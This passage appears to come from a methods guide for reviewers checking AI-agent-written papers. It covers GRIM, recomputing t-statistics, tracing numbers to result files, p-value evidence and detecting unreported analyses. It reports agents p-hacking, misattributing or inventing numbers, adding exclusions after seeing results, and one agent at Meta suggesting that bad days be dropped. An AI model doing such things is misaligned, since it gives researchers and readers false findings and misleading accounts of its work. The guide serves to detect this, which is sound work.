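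(M − 0.5 × 10^−D) × N ≤ S < (M + 0.5 × 10^−D) × N

In the invented manuscript, the tutor group's mean is 7.46 for 40 students, so the total must lie between 298.2 and 298.6. No whole number falls in that range. A total of 298 gives a mean of 7.45, and 299 gives 7.475, which most software prints as 7.48. The comparison group's mean of 6.60 is possible, because 264 points among 40 students gives exactly that mean.

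Dividing 291 points among 39 students does give a mean of 7.46. The analysis most likely left out one student, and the paper doesn't mention it.

The quiz's ten items don't affect the test because each student's score is a total in whole points. If the paper had instead averaged the items for each student, the reviewer would have to replace N with N times the number of items, here 400. For means printed to two decimals, the test detects nothing once this number reaches 100, and it is weak well before that. With 40 people, about 40% of two-decimal endings are possible, so a mistyped mean has roughly a 40% chance of passing. Percentages are easier to test because a percentage with one decimal place is a fraction with three, so the test can work for groups of up to 1,000.

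Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles and could test 71 of them. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles, and for nine they obtained either the data or enough detail to check the results. All nine contained reporting errors. One author had selected the wrong cells in an Excel formula, and several had given the wrong sample size. In one study, the researchers had excluded several participants from the analysis but not from the reported count, as seems to have happened in the invented manuscript.

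GRIM can also lead to false accusations. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over experiments on whether men respond to the smell of women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each attractiveness score as a single whole-number rating and found several impossible means. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, and once the test accounted for this, some of those means became possible. Ages can cause the same problem, since some researchers record them in fractions of a year. Dropping a final zero can also change the result. With 16 whole-number scores, a mean can round to 3.4 but not to 3.40.

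It is safest to report a failure conditionally, by saying that 7.46 is impossible if the quiz was marked in whole points and 40 students took it. An extension called GRIMMER applies the same reasoning to standard deviations, but it is more sensitive to rounding and to the formula the authors used.

### Recomputing t from the means

For a comparison of two groups, a reviewer can also recompute the test statistic from the means, standard deviations and group sizes:

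t = (M₁ − M₂) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the weighted average of the two variances (the squared standard deviations). Each variance is weighted by its group size minus one. Both standard deviations in the invented manuscript are 1.84, so s is also 1.84. The means differ by 0.86 and each group has 40 students, so t is 2.09.

The paper reports 2.08, but this is not evidence of a mistake, because the printed means and standard deviations are rounded and the unrounded values could give any t from 2.06 to 2.12. Brown and Heathers point out that perfect agreement can be more suspicious when one of the means is impossible, because it suggests that someone got the test statistic by typing the printed numbers into a calculator.

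The recomputed t helps to explain the impossible mean, because it is 2.08 with 39 students in the tutor group. If 40 students did take the quiz and 7.46 is a typing error for 7.45 or 7.48, t would be about 2.07 or 2.13, and rounding in the standard deviations cannot bring either to 2.08. Tutor groups of 37 or 41 could also have a mean of 7.46, but they would give a t of about 2.05 or 2.11.

The numbers still conflict, because 39 and 40 students give 77 degrees of freedom and the paper reports 78. The reviewer can now ask the authors how many students in the tutor group took the quiz and, if one is missing, why. The student may have been ill that day. The reviewer would need the data to see how including the student would affect the result, and a later section covers this.

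Large discrepancies often have a simple cause, such as standard errors mislabeled as standard deviations. That mistake makes the recomputed t too big by a factor of about the square root of the group size, or more than six for groups of 40.

### Tracing each number to a result file

A number can pass all these checks and still be wrong. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) notes that GRIM and statcheck were not designed for papers in which a language model can make up entire tables. The reviewer also needs the files. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Text* that a review of the text alone cannot reliably reveal that an agent typed results into the code or never implemented a described method.

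*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows why searching the files for each number in a paper doesn't work as a test of whether the numbers are traceable. The study examined a benchmark in which nine AI agents each tried to write follow-up papers to 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences. The benchmark's organisers published each agent's complete working directory, so outsiders could look for the source of every number.

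The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand. After they set aside settings and extraction errors, 211 results remained, of which 158 were traceable to the right source. Of the other 53, only 6 were missing from the files. The remaining 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way. Some examples:

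| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| The proposed encoder's relative error, 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different run |
| The proposed method's fidelity, 0.9992 | The baseline method's fidelity |
| An error at one setting, 0.144 | The error of a different version of the model |
| An overhead multiplier, 1.57 | The time one step took, in seconds |
| An encoder's result, 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

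A large project's files contain thousands of values, and many of them are the same to two or three digits. In the samples, a simple search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also looks at the words around each number. It uses no language model and works as follows:

1. It extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and keeps those with at least two significant digits. It also records the context, which is the nearby text or, for a number in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
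2. It collects the values in the result files, along with their own labels, such as column names. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number there doesn't prove that an experiment produced it.
3. It finds every value that rounds to the number in the paper. For a percentage, it also tries multiplying by 100, so that 0.0804 can match 8.04%. Matches from bulk data, such as very long lists, don't count.
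4. It scores how well the words around each match fit the words around the claim, and keeps the best score.
5. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

If C is the set of meaningful words around the claim and E is the set around the match, the score in step 4 is the number of words they share, divided by √(number of different words in the two sets combined × number of words in C). For example, if C has nine words, E has four and they share three, there are ten different words in total, so the score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or about 0.32. The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the score of every decoy. The decoys guard against coincidental matches. If the decoy 0.4575 fits the files just as well as the reported 0.4583, then finding 0.4583 there is weak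 evidence for the claim.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than every decoy, so the checker certified the reported number. The encoder result of 0.1000 in the table matched 24 values, but the highest-scoring match was a configuration setting, at 0.11. The checker did not certify the result, and the human annotator also judged it misattributed.

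The researchers fixed this setting before labelling any numbers. With it, the checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. Most of the gain over a simple search came from the context score. The decoys did not improve accuracy on the labelled results, but when the researchers gave the checker deliberately wrong numbers, the decoys reduced the share it certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

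The checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers. It often misses one because the sentence contains several results, which dilutes the context score, or because a log line with a vague label scores higher than the right entry. In the held-out test sample, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers were traceable, so a reviewer who treated "uncertified" as "false" would be wrong about most of them.

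A language model makes different mistakes from the checker. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The checker accepted 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers overall. On the results the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable. A sensible procedure is to accept the numbers that both methods accept and check the rest by hand, starting with those that support the main claim.

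These rates come from one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team. The papers were in the physical and computational sciences, where agents save results differently from someone analysing a survey. The share of misattributed numbers may differ elsewhere, but the same mistake is easy to make in a regression table, for instance by printing the full-sample estimate in the column for women.

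Recomputing a number from the raw data is more thorough than looking for it in saved results. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), a writing agent must supply a few lines of code for each number, and a program reruns the code and compares the result. In a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had added while revising papers, two AI auditors agreed that 13 were wrong. Recomputation caught 12 of the 13. Looking up stored values caught only one, because many of the numbers were new calculations that no file contained. Recomputation also wrongly flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers. It can miss errors when the code calculates something slightly different from what the sentence describes. In one case, the code counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others.

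Whether the check runs automatically also matters. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had an agent revise the papers. None of these errors survived when the check ran automatically after every edit, but when the agent could choose whether to run it, about as many survived as with no check at all. So an author's statement that the agent had access to a checking tool is weak evidence that errors were caught.

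Even a number that a reviewer has traced and recomputed may come from an analysis chosen for its result. GPT-6-Luna's false findings in the simulated trials would probably pass every check in this section, because a result file doesn't show how many other analyses the agent ran or why it reported this one.

For the invented manuscript, the reviewer should ask for the output file that contains the mean of 7.46 and the code that produced it. The file should give the number of students included in that mean. If it is 39, the code should show where the fortieth student dropped out of the data.

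## Judging a result that is barely significant

Suppose the fortieth student in the invented manuscript can be accounted for, and the tutor's benefit still has a p-value of 0.041. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely such a result is when there is an effect, compared with when there is none. Many readers would call the evidence fairly strong because a p-value this small comes up only about 4% of the time when there is no effect, but a p-value just below 0.05 is also unusual when there is an effect.

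### How much evidence a p-value carries

In *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) simulate a long series of drug trials in which half of the drugs do nothing. Among trials with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% of the drugs are useless, and typically nearer half. Among those with a p-value close to 0.01, at least 7% are useless, and typically about 15%. A useless drug gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 in 1% of trials. For a drug that works, the chance depends on how large the effect is relative to the standard error, but it never exceeds about 3.7%. A very effective drug rarely gives a p-value in that range, because its p-values are nearly always much smaller.

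The Bayes factor puts this comparison into one number, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect is real than if it is zero. Multiplying it by the prior odds (the odds on a real effect before anyone saw the data) gives the odds afterwards. An exact Bayes factor requires assumptions about how large the effect might be, but an upper bound requires only the p-value:

Bayes factor ≤ 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

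Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. The last three columns below give the highest probability of a real effect that the bound allows, for three prior odds.

| P-value | Largest Bayes factor | Prior odds 1 to 1 | Prior odds 1 to 4 | Prior odds 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 71% | 38% | 20% |
| 0.041 | 2.8 | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 89% | 67% | 44% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 93% | 78% | 58% |
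| 0.001 | 53 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

A reviewer who expects one in five AI tutors of this kind to work starts with odds of 1 to 4. After reading the invented manuscript, that reviewer should put the chance of a real effect at 41% or less.

*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) gives three conditions for the bound to hold. The p-value must be below about 0.37. It must come from a valid test, one in which every p-value is equally likely when there is no effect. The null hypothesis must also be precise, meaning that the effect could plausibly be zero or very close to it. A trial that adds steroids to chemotherapy meets this last condition, because the steroids might well do nothing. A trial comparing chemotherapy with a new radiation therapy does not, because nobody would expect two such different treatments to work equally well. Adding an AI tutor is more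 like adding steroids, since the tutor could plausibly have little or no effect.

The last condition is, roughly, that if the effect is real, small sizes are more plausible than large ones. Without this condition, the bound is somewhat higher. If the reviewer assumes an effect of exactly the size observed, in either direction, the manuscript's Bayes factor reaches about 4. That would raise prior odds of 1 to 4 to even odds, but this assumption uses the data to choose the hypothesis.

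A trial of an HIV vaccine in Thailand shows that evidence can be much weaker than readers infer from the p-value. Of the roughly 8,200 people in each group, 74 caught HIV on placebo and 51 on the vaccine. The one-sided p-value was 0.02, which many people would misread as odds of 50 to 1 that the vaccine works. Bayarri and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 4 using the trial team's assumptions about the vaccine's likely effectiveness, and no set of assumptions could raise it above 8.35.

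The bound has a weakness in large studies. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) points out that it stays the same whatever the sample size, while a real Bayes factor changes. In a survey of a million people, any effect large enough to matter would almost certainly give a p-value far below 0.04, so a p-value of 0.04 can be evidence against such an effect.

Choosing an analysis for its result weakens the evidence more, because the test is then no longer valid. In the simulated employment trials, GPT-6-Luna was about equally likely to report a significant result with and without a real effect, so a significant result had a Bayes factor of about 1. The figure of 2.8 for the invented manuscript therefore applies only if its agent did not choose the analysis this way.

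### Why small studies exaggerate effects

The tutor group in the manuscript scored 0.86 points higher on the ten-point quiz, which is 0.47 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.68 points, or about 0.02 to 0.91 standard deviations. The true benefit could be too small for any teacher to notice or very large.

The estimate is also probably too high because of the winner's curse. With 40 students per group, a difference has to reach about 0.45 standard deviations to be significant. Suppose the tutor's true effect is 0.2, which corresponds to the median correlation of 0.10 in the large replication project. The trial would have only about 14% power, and the significant estimates would average about 0.56, nearly three times the true effect. The confidence interval doesn't fix this, because only about 80% of the 95% intervals from significant results would contain the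 true value.

A significant result is also weaker evidence when the study has low power. Bayarri and colleagues divide a study's power by its significance threshold to get how many times more likely a significant result is when the effect is real than when there is no effect. With the conventional 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, the ratio is 16. They apply this to an experiment that tested whether reminding 71 Asian-American students of their Asian identity made them more patient about money. Assuming an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, which is typical of similar experiments, they estimate that the study had 19% power, for a ratio of 3.8.

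A rule that rewards significance makes small, noisy studies attractive. McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) observe in *Abandon Statistical Significance* that a researcher with a fixed budget is more likely to get at least one significant result from many of them than from a few large studies.

### Judging several p-values together

When a paper reports several studies, a reviewer can also check whether the p-values are plausible as a set. A study with 80% power gives a p-value below 0.01 about 59% of the time, and one between 0.01 and 0.05 about 21% of the time. The chance that three significant results all fall between 0.01 and 0.05 is (0.21/0.80)³, or about 2%. With 50% power it is 10%, but then the chance of getting three significant results from three studies is only 12.5%. If a paper reports p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, either the results were lucky or the paper leaves something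 out. The calculation assumes independent studies, so it doesn't apply to three outcomes measured on the same people.

P-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in 2014, applies similar reasoning to only the significant p-values from a larger set of studies. If none of the effects is real and nobody has selected results, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. Real effects produce more values near 0.01 than near 0.04. A cluster of values just under 0.05 suggests that researchers kept analysing until they crossed the threshold.

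*An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) describes two kinds of p-curve test. The simpler one counts how many of the significant p-values are below 0.025. It needs at least five results, because four out of four p-values would fall below 0.025 by chance 6% of the time. The other combines the exact p-values, usually after dividing each by 0.05. A further test checks whether the curve is flatter than studies with 33% power would produce, which would suggest that the evidence is weak.

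Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) advise against using these tests at all. In *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, they show that the tests lack the properties their inventors claimed for them. Among other faults, the tests violate monotonicity, the principle that a stronger result should never weaken the overall conclusion. For example, P-curve ignores a p-value of 0.051 because it is above the 0.05 cutoff, but if the same study had given 0.049, the result would count against a real effect.

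Some versions are also very sensitive to single results. If four studies each have p = 0.045 and a fifth has p = 0.000001, Fisher's method of combining them gives p = 0.013 in favour of real effects, almost entirely because of the fifth. Morey and Davis-Stober's *P-curve analysis app* shows how much each study contributes, so a reviewer can check whether the combined result depends mostly on one study.

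*How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?* (2025), a reply on a blog that favours the rival z-curve method, objects that a method's performance depends on the scenarios simulated, and that the same method can be unreliable for some purposes and useful for others. P-curve has a narrow purpose. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) notes that it suits studies of a single underlying effect and can't directly test for missing null results, because it ignores null results even when they are available.

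Z-curve handles studies that differ in power. It converts each p-value to a z-statistic, fits a mixture of several distributions to the significant ones, and uses the fit to estimate their average power. A later post on the same blog, *is z curve just another p curve* (2026), argues that p-curve overestimates power when studies vary. For the 100 psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration repeated, p-curve predicted that 91% of the replications would succeed, but 36% did. Some of the replications may have failed because they differed from the original studies. Z-curve has to estimate a whole distribution, so it is of little use on the handful of results in one paper.

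Bunching tests, also called caliper tests, compare how many results fall just above and just below the significance threshold. In a narrow window around z = 1.96, about half should fall on each side. A surplus on the significant side suggests p-hacking or publication bias. Briggs and colleagues cite work with confidential journal submissions which found that the bunching was already present at first submission and that peer review did little to change it.

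Caliper tests need about 200 results inside the window to detect a 60–40 split with 80% power. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), the standard window contained three results, one of them on the significant side, which is too few to support a conclusion either way. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, write that a hump near the threshold can arise from the distribution of true effects, so caliper tests can also raise false alarms.

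Elliott and colleagues also found that the available tests are poor at catching a researcher who tries several analyses and reports the smallest p-value. This pushes the p-values toward zero and seldom produces a cluster just under 0.05. Suppose an agent runs 100 independent tests of effects that don't exist and reports the best one. If it does this many times, about 93% of its significant p-values will be below 0.025. For honest studies of real effects with 80% power, the figure is only 89%, so the agent's false findings would look at least as convincing on the p-curve test that counts values below 0.025. The honest studies would look better on the tests that combine exact values, because about 74% of their significant p-values are below 0.01, compared with 64% of the agent's. But given enough results, the agent's findings would still pass those tests as evidence of real effects. In practice,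 analyses of one dataset overlap, which makes the distortion smaller, but a p-curve that looks healthy is still weak evidence that the findings in a set of agent-written papers are real.

None of these methods can help with the invented manuscript, which has only one p-value.

### The dispute over the threshold

Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed a threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. They would call results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive", and they did not want journals to reject papers for falling in that range. Part of their case is the weak Bayes factor at 0.05. They also estimate what share of significant findings are false:

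False positive share = αφ / (αφ + power × (1 − φ))

Here α is the threshold and φ is the proportion of tested null hypotheses that are true. They suggest that the prior odds in psychology experiments may be about 1 to 10, which makes φ equal to 10/11. Even with perfect power, a third of findings significant at 0.05 would then be false. At a threshold of 0.005, about 5% would be false.

Replication results also seemed to support a threshold of 0.005. In psychology, 50% of original findings with p below 0.005 replicated, against 24% of those with p between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the figures were 85% and 44%, but from only 16 studies. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 would require samples about 70% larger to keep 80% power.

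In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) replied that the psychology comparison has a p-value of 0.015, so it is only suggestive by the proposed standard. P-hacking could explain some of the gap, because it tends to leave p-values just under 0.05. About half of the findings that met the stricter standard also failed to replicate. Lakens and colleagues also worried that larger samples would leave less money for replications and push researchers towards participants who are easy to recruit, such as students. They would prefer researchers to choose a threshold before collecting data and justify it by how harmful each kind of error would be.

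How much a lower significance threshold helps depends on prior odds that nobody can measure well. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, calculates that a lower threshold reduces the share of false findings, even after allowing for the real effects it misses, but that the size of the reduction varies greatly with the assumed odds. Machete also objects to judging p-values by Bayes factors, because much of the disagreement between the two comes from assigning a large prior probability to an effect of exactly zero.

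McShane and colleagues would drop thresholds altogether. They argue that few effects in the social and biomedical sciences are exactly zero, so readers learn little when a study rejects zero. They also show that the 0.005 proposal can give inconsistent verdicts when two studies of the same question have p-values of 0.003 and 0.02. If the 0.003 study comes first, the other successfully replicates it. If the 0.02 study comes first, its finding is not significant under the new rule but the second study's is, so the replication counts as a failure. McShane and colleagues would treat the p-value as a continuous quantity and weigh it alongside the design, the data quality, earlier evidence and the plausibility of the mechanism. Many of the researchers who proposed the 0.005 threshold also prefer other methods, but they saw no agreement on which one should replace significance testing.

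Lakens and colleagues agree that one p-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence, and this agreement is more useful than the dispute for judging a single paper. A stricter threshold would also offer limited protection against coding agents, because they can run many tests. In 300 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.005 is 78%, and some agents in the simulated employment trials ran more than 300 tests.

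### Language models and the 0.05 cliff

Researchers often treat results on either side of p = 0.05 as contradictory. Suppose a tutor raises girls' scores by 0.50 standard deviations (p = 0.04) and boys' by 0.40 (p = 0.10), each with a standard error of 0.24. The difference between the two effects is 0.10 (p = 0.77), which doesn't support a claim that the tutor works only for girls.

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether language models make the same mistake. In one scenario, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. They varied the p-value and asked which drug was more likely to help a new patient, with "cannot be determined" as an option. They also asked which drug the model would advise doctors to prescribe. Each model answered each version 100 times. The table gives the number of answers that favoured drug A.

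| Model | Prediction, p = 0.049 | Prediction, p = 0.051 | Advice, p = 0.049 | Advice, p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 Mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 |

If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is one minus half the p-value, or about 97.5% in both cases. A cautious analyst could reasonably answer "cannot be determined", but would then have to give the same answer at p = 0.049.

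Some models even misdescribed the data. In a third question, models had to choose the most accurate summary of a study in which one group of cancer patients had lived 8.2 months on average and another 7.5. In the version that did not limit the answers to the patients in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the statement that the first group had lived longer every time in 100 trials when p was 0.049, but never when p was 0.051.

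Warnings in the prompt did not solve the problem. The researchers added the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values, one of which warns against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. With all six included, the number of Claude 3 Haiku predictions favouring drug A at p = 0.051 fell from 100 to 0. O3 Mini improved with only the threshold principle, but it still favoured drug A in just 37 predictions.

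These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the rates may no longer apply. A reviewer can test a current model by giving it the same results with p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 and comparing its descriptions. In an agent-drafted paper, a reviewer can also look for any contrast between a "significant" and a "non-significant" result and ask for a direct test of the difference.

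### What to ask the author for

The invented manuscript should report the effect in quiz points, with its interval, wherever it states the main result. "The tutor group scored 0.86 points higher (95% interval 0.04 to 1.68)" is much more informative than "p = 0.041". The manuscript should also explain whether a gain of only 0.04 points would be worth the cost of the tutor.

To judge a trial's power, a reader needs to know the smallest worthwhile effect, how likely a trial with 40 students per group was to detect it, and whether the researchers worked this out beforehand. Some researchers instead calculate power from the effect they observed, which adds no information because it only restates the p-value. A result with p = 0.041, for example, always has an "observed power" of about 53%.

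That percentage is useful for planning a replication. Even if the observed effect were exactly right, a replication of the same size would reach significance only about half the time, so the authors would learn little from a second trial with 40 students per group. If they planned the replication around the published effect of 0.47, they would recruit about 73 students per group, which gives less than a 25% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. Detecting that effect with 80% power would take nearly 400 per group. They should also fix the outcome, exclusions and test in a preregistered plan before the first student takes the quiz.

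## Finding analyses that were run but not reported

A p-value of 0.041 is weak evidence when it comes from one planned test, and weaker when an agent found it after two dozen attempts. Readers can seldom tell from the paper which happened, but the author's records often show it.

### What to ask the author for

A reviewer should request five things:

1. The analysis plan, with a date that someone other than the author can confirm, such as a registry's timestamp.
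2. Every prompt, word for word, including prompts from sessions the author abandoned, because rewording a request after a dull answer is also selection.
3. The full session logs, with the output of each command.
4. The version history of the code.
5. A count of the analyses that bear on the main claim, and an explanation of how the author counted them.

Code history is the easiest record to share, but it misses much of the search. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran GPT-6-Luna on subsets of the fast-food restaurant data, in 97.9% of runs the agent ran an analysis before saving any script. It typed its code straight into the terminal, which leaves a trace in the session log but not in the saved files. In about 23.5% of runs, the agent also edited its final analysis script after it started writing the report, so a reviewer should check whether late edits changed the result.

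A reviewer should count the tests from the log, because agents' own counts vary widely. In 200 runs on the full restaurant data with the treatment shuffled, GPT-6.1-Sol reported anywhere from 12 to 1,252 tests. Some runs probably did search more than others, but there is also more than one way to count. A single command can fit hundreds of regressions in a loop, so the reviewer should count the estimates returned rather than the commands.

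Some systems try to enforce reporting of how many tests were run. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that carries out whole research projects. If a draft reports two or more p-values, the system's code requires the draft to state how many tests the system ran and how it corrected for them. A draft with only one p-value doesn't trigger the rule, even if that p-value is the best of many.

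### Comparing the plan, the log and the paper

*Kurate* cites growing evidence that peer reviewers don't check most study registrations. A tool called RegCheck automates the comparison between a registration and its paper, but a reviewer can also do it by hand in less than an hour.

The choices to compare are the outcome, the exclusions, the subgroup, the controls and the stopping rule (the rule for when to stop collecting data). For each choice, the reviewer finds where the reported option first appears in the log. If the agent had already seen a result on the main claim by then, that result may have influenced the choice.

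The authors of the invented manuscript have no plan, but they send the log. It shows the following:

| Choice | In the invented paper | In the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Quiz score | Quiz score, a second quiz two weeks later, self-rated confidence, hours of study |
| Exclusions | None mentioned | Nobody; students who missed a lesson; students who finished the quiz in under three minutes |
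| Subgroup | All students | All students |
| Controls | None | None; the previous term's grades |
| Stopping rule | None mentioned | The data file was already complete |

The agent first compared the quiz scores of all 80 students, which gave t = 1.68 and p = 0.097. It wrote the three-minute rule afterwards. The rule removed one student in the tutor group who had scored 2, which explains the impossible mean. Restoring that student lowers the tutor group's mean from 7.46 to 7.33 and raises its standard deviation from 1.84 to 2.01. The benefit shrinks to 0.73 points, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 1.58.

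A three-minute rule is defensible, since a student who rushes may not be trying. But the tutor might make some students overconfident and careless, and excluding them would then hide part of the tutor's effect. The authors should report the result for all 80 students and say that they added the exclusion after seeing that result.

The log can't settle every row of the table. The researchers finished recruiting before the agent started, so only they can say whether they had planned on 80 students or stopped when the results looked good.

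### What 24 analyses do to the p-value

The invented log contains analyses for all 24 combinations of four outcomes, three exclusion rules and two sets of controls. Only the analysis reported in the paper is significant. If the tutor had no effect on any outcome and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%.

The tests are far from independent, because they use the same students and often the same scores. If all 24 always agreed, the chance of at least one false positive would be only 5%. If the six analyses of each outcome always agreed but the four outcomes were unrelated, it would be 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%. The true figure is between 5% and 71%.

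Correlation between the 24 tests doesn't change the average number of false positives, which is 24 × 0.05, or 1.2. It makes them cluster, so most ineffective tutors would produce none and a few would produce several. Real effects also cluster, because a tutor that improved quiz scores should improve them under most exclusion rules. One isolated significant result is therefore less convincing than six for the same outcome.

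The researchers can calculate a correction that allows for the overlap between analyses. They shuffle the labels showing which students had the tutor, run all 24 analyses on the shuffled data and record the smallest p-value. They repeat this several thousand times, and the corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value was 0.041 or less. Each student's scores stay together, which preserves the correlations between them. A Bonferroni correction doesn't account for those correlations and gives 24 × 0.041, or 0.98. Without a plan, neither correction is guaranteed to be enough, because both cover only the analyses that the agent ran.

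### When the log is missing or incomplete

A missing log isn't evidence of misconduct, because researchers lose logs for innocent reasons. But without a log or a plan, nobody can tell whether p = 0.041 came from the only test run or was the lowest of 24. In that case, the reviewer should ask the authors to call the finding exploratory until they have tested it on new data.

A reader can sometimes tell from a log that it is incomplete. If the first prompt already includes a three-minute exclusion, someone had probably looked at the data before that session began. If the paper reports a number that no command in the log produced, that number must have come from another session or from work done by hand.

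Logs are also better at recording what an agent did than why it did it. Gunsilius and colleagues could see only summaries of the GPT models' reasoning, so they treat their count of times an agent compared results as a minimum.

The published statistics cannot replace the records. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) describes researchers who report their estimate honestly but calculate several standard errors for it and report the smallest. For two-sided tests, under certain independence conditions, this leaves no pattern that a statistical test could detect, even across a whole literature. It can also make ineffective treatments look effective. A reviewer who sees an unusual standard error should ask which others the author tried.

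### An audit of A/B tests at Meta

Companies that run many experiments have begun to audit these logs routinely. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff with this work. The agent's language model chooses which procedures to run, but fixed code calculates every number. A program also rejects any formal report that has an empty section or a table it can't trace to an analysis.

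These precautions keep the numbers correct, but they don't stop selection. In several sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as dropping the days on which a new version had done badly. Some staff asked for this sort of help outright, occasionally with success. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" with a significant result, and another asked the agent to look for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date".

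A four-week test contains 22 seven-day periods. Testing only four that don't overlap gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive, if the weeks are independent.

Meta now audits completed sessions for three things, whether the user asked for them or the agent proposed them:

- searches across outcomes or time periods for a significant result
- exclusions added after the results were known
- extensions of a running test after someone had looked at the results

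Staff may explore freely when looking for a fault, but they should base decisions to launch a product on the outcomes, success criteria and duration they fixed before the test. Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions the audit flags or how many it misses, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works. A journal reviewer can still search a log for the same three things, and searching the prompts for the word "significant" is a good way to start.

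### What a plan for an agent must specify

An ordinary preregistration fixes the hypothesis and the test. If an agent does the work, the plan also has to fix the agent, because a different model or a reworded prompt may lead to a different analysis. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for studies in which AI agents are the participants, and most of it suits agents that analyse data. It asks for:

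- the exact model version and the date of access, since a provider can change a model without changing its name
- the complete prompts, word for word, including any standing instructions
- settings such as the random seed, the time limit and the number of retries
- the main outcome, the test and the rule for interpreting it
- the rules for excluding failed or malformed responses
- the history of pilot work, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses

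An analysis plan should also state which files the agent may open, how many times it will run, and which run will be reported. Otherwise, a researcher can run the agent ten times, follow the plan each time, and publish only the best run.

A plan can allow adjustments if it states the rule for them beforehand. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers plan to switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

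Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because expense used to limit how many analyses researchers could try. This is a reply to the objection that preregistration is pointless when anyone can afford to repeat an experiment. Sharing the final code doesn't reveal the unreported analyses either, since it lets others repeat only the analysis that was reported.

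A more serious objection is that a researcher can try many analyses first and then register the one with the best result. The pilot history is meant to prevent this, but a dishonest author can leave things out of it. Vaccaro's template also requires researchers to confirm that they haven't started collecting data, but this means little for a public dataset, which anyone could have analysed the day before registering. For a study of public data, a reviewer should give the plan less weight unless the author can show when they first had access to the data.

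### Testing on held-out data

A complete plan removes selection, but it also takes away the freedom to explore that makes agents useful. Held-out data remove selection from the final test and still let the agent explore. Before the agent sees any data, someone sets aside part of it where the agent can't read it. The agent then searches the rest as widely as it likes and commits to one analysis. Someone else runs that code once on the held-out part, and the p-value from this run is valid however long the search was.

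Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, logged a search in which several agents independently looked for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The agents found methods that improved on the original study's benchmarks. Shin then evaluated these methods on held-out data to separate real improvements from ones that merely fitted the sample.

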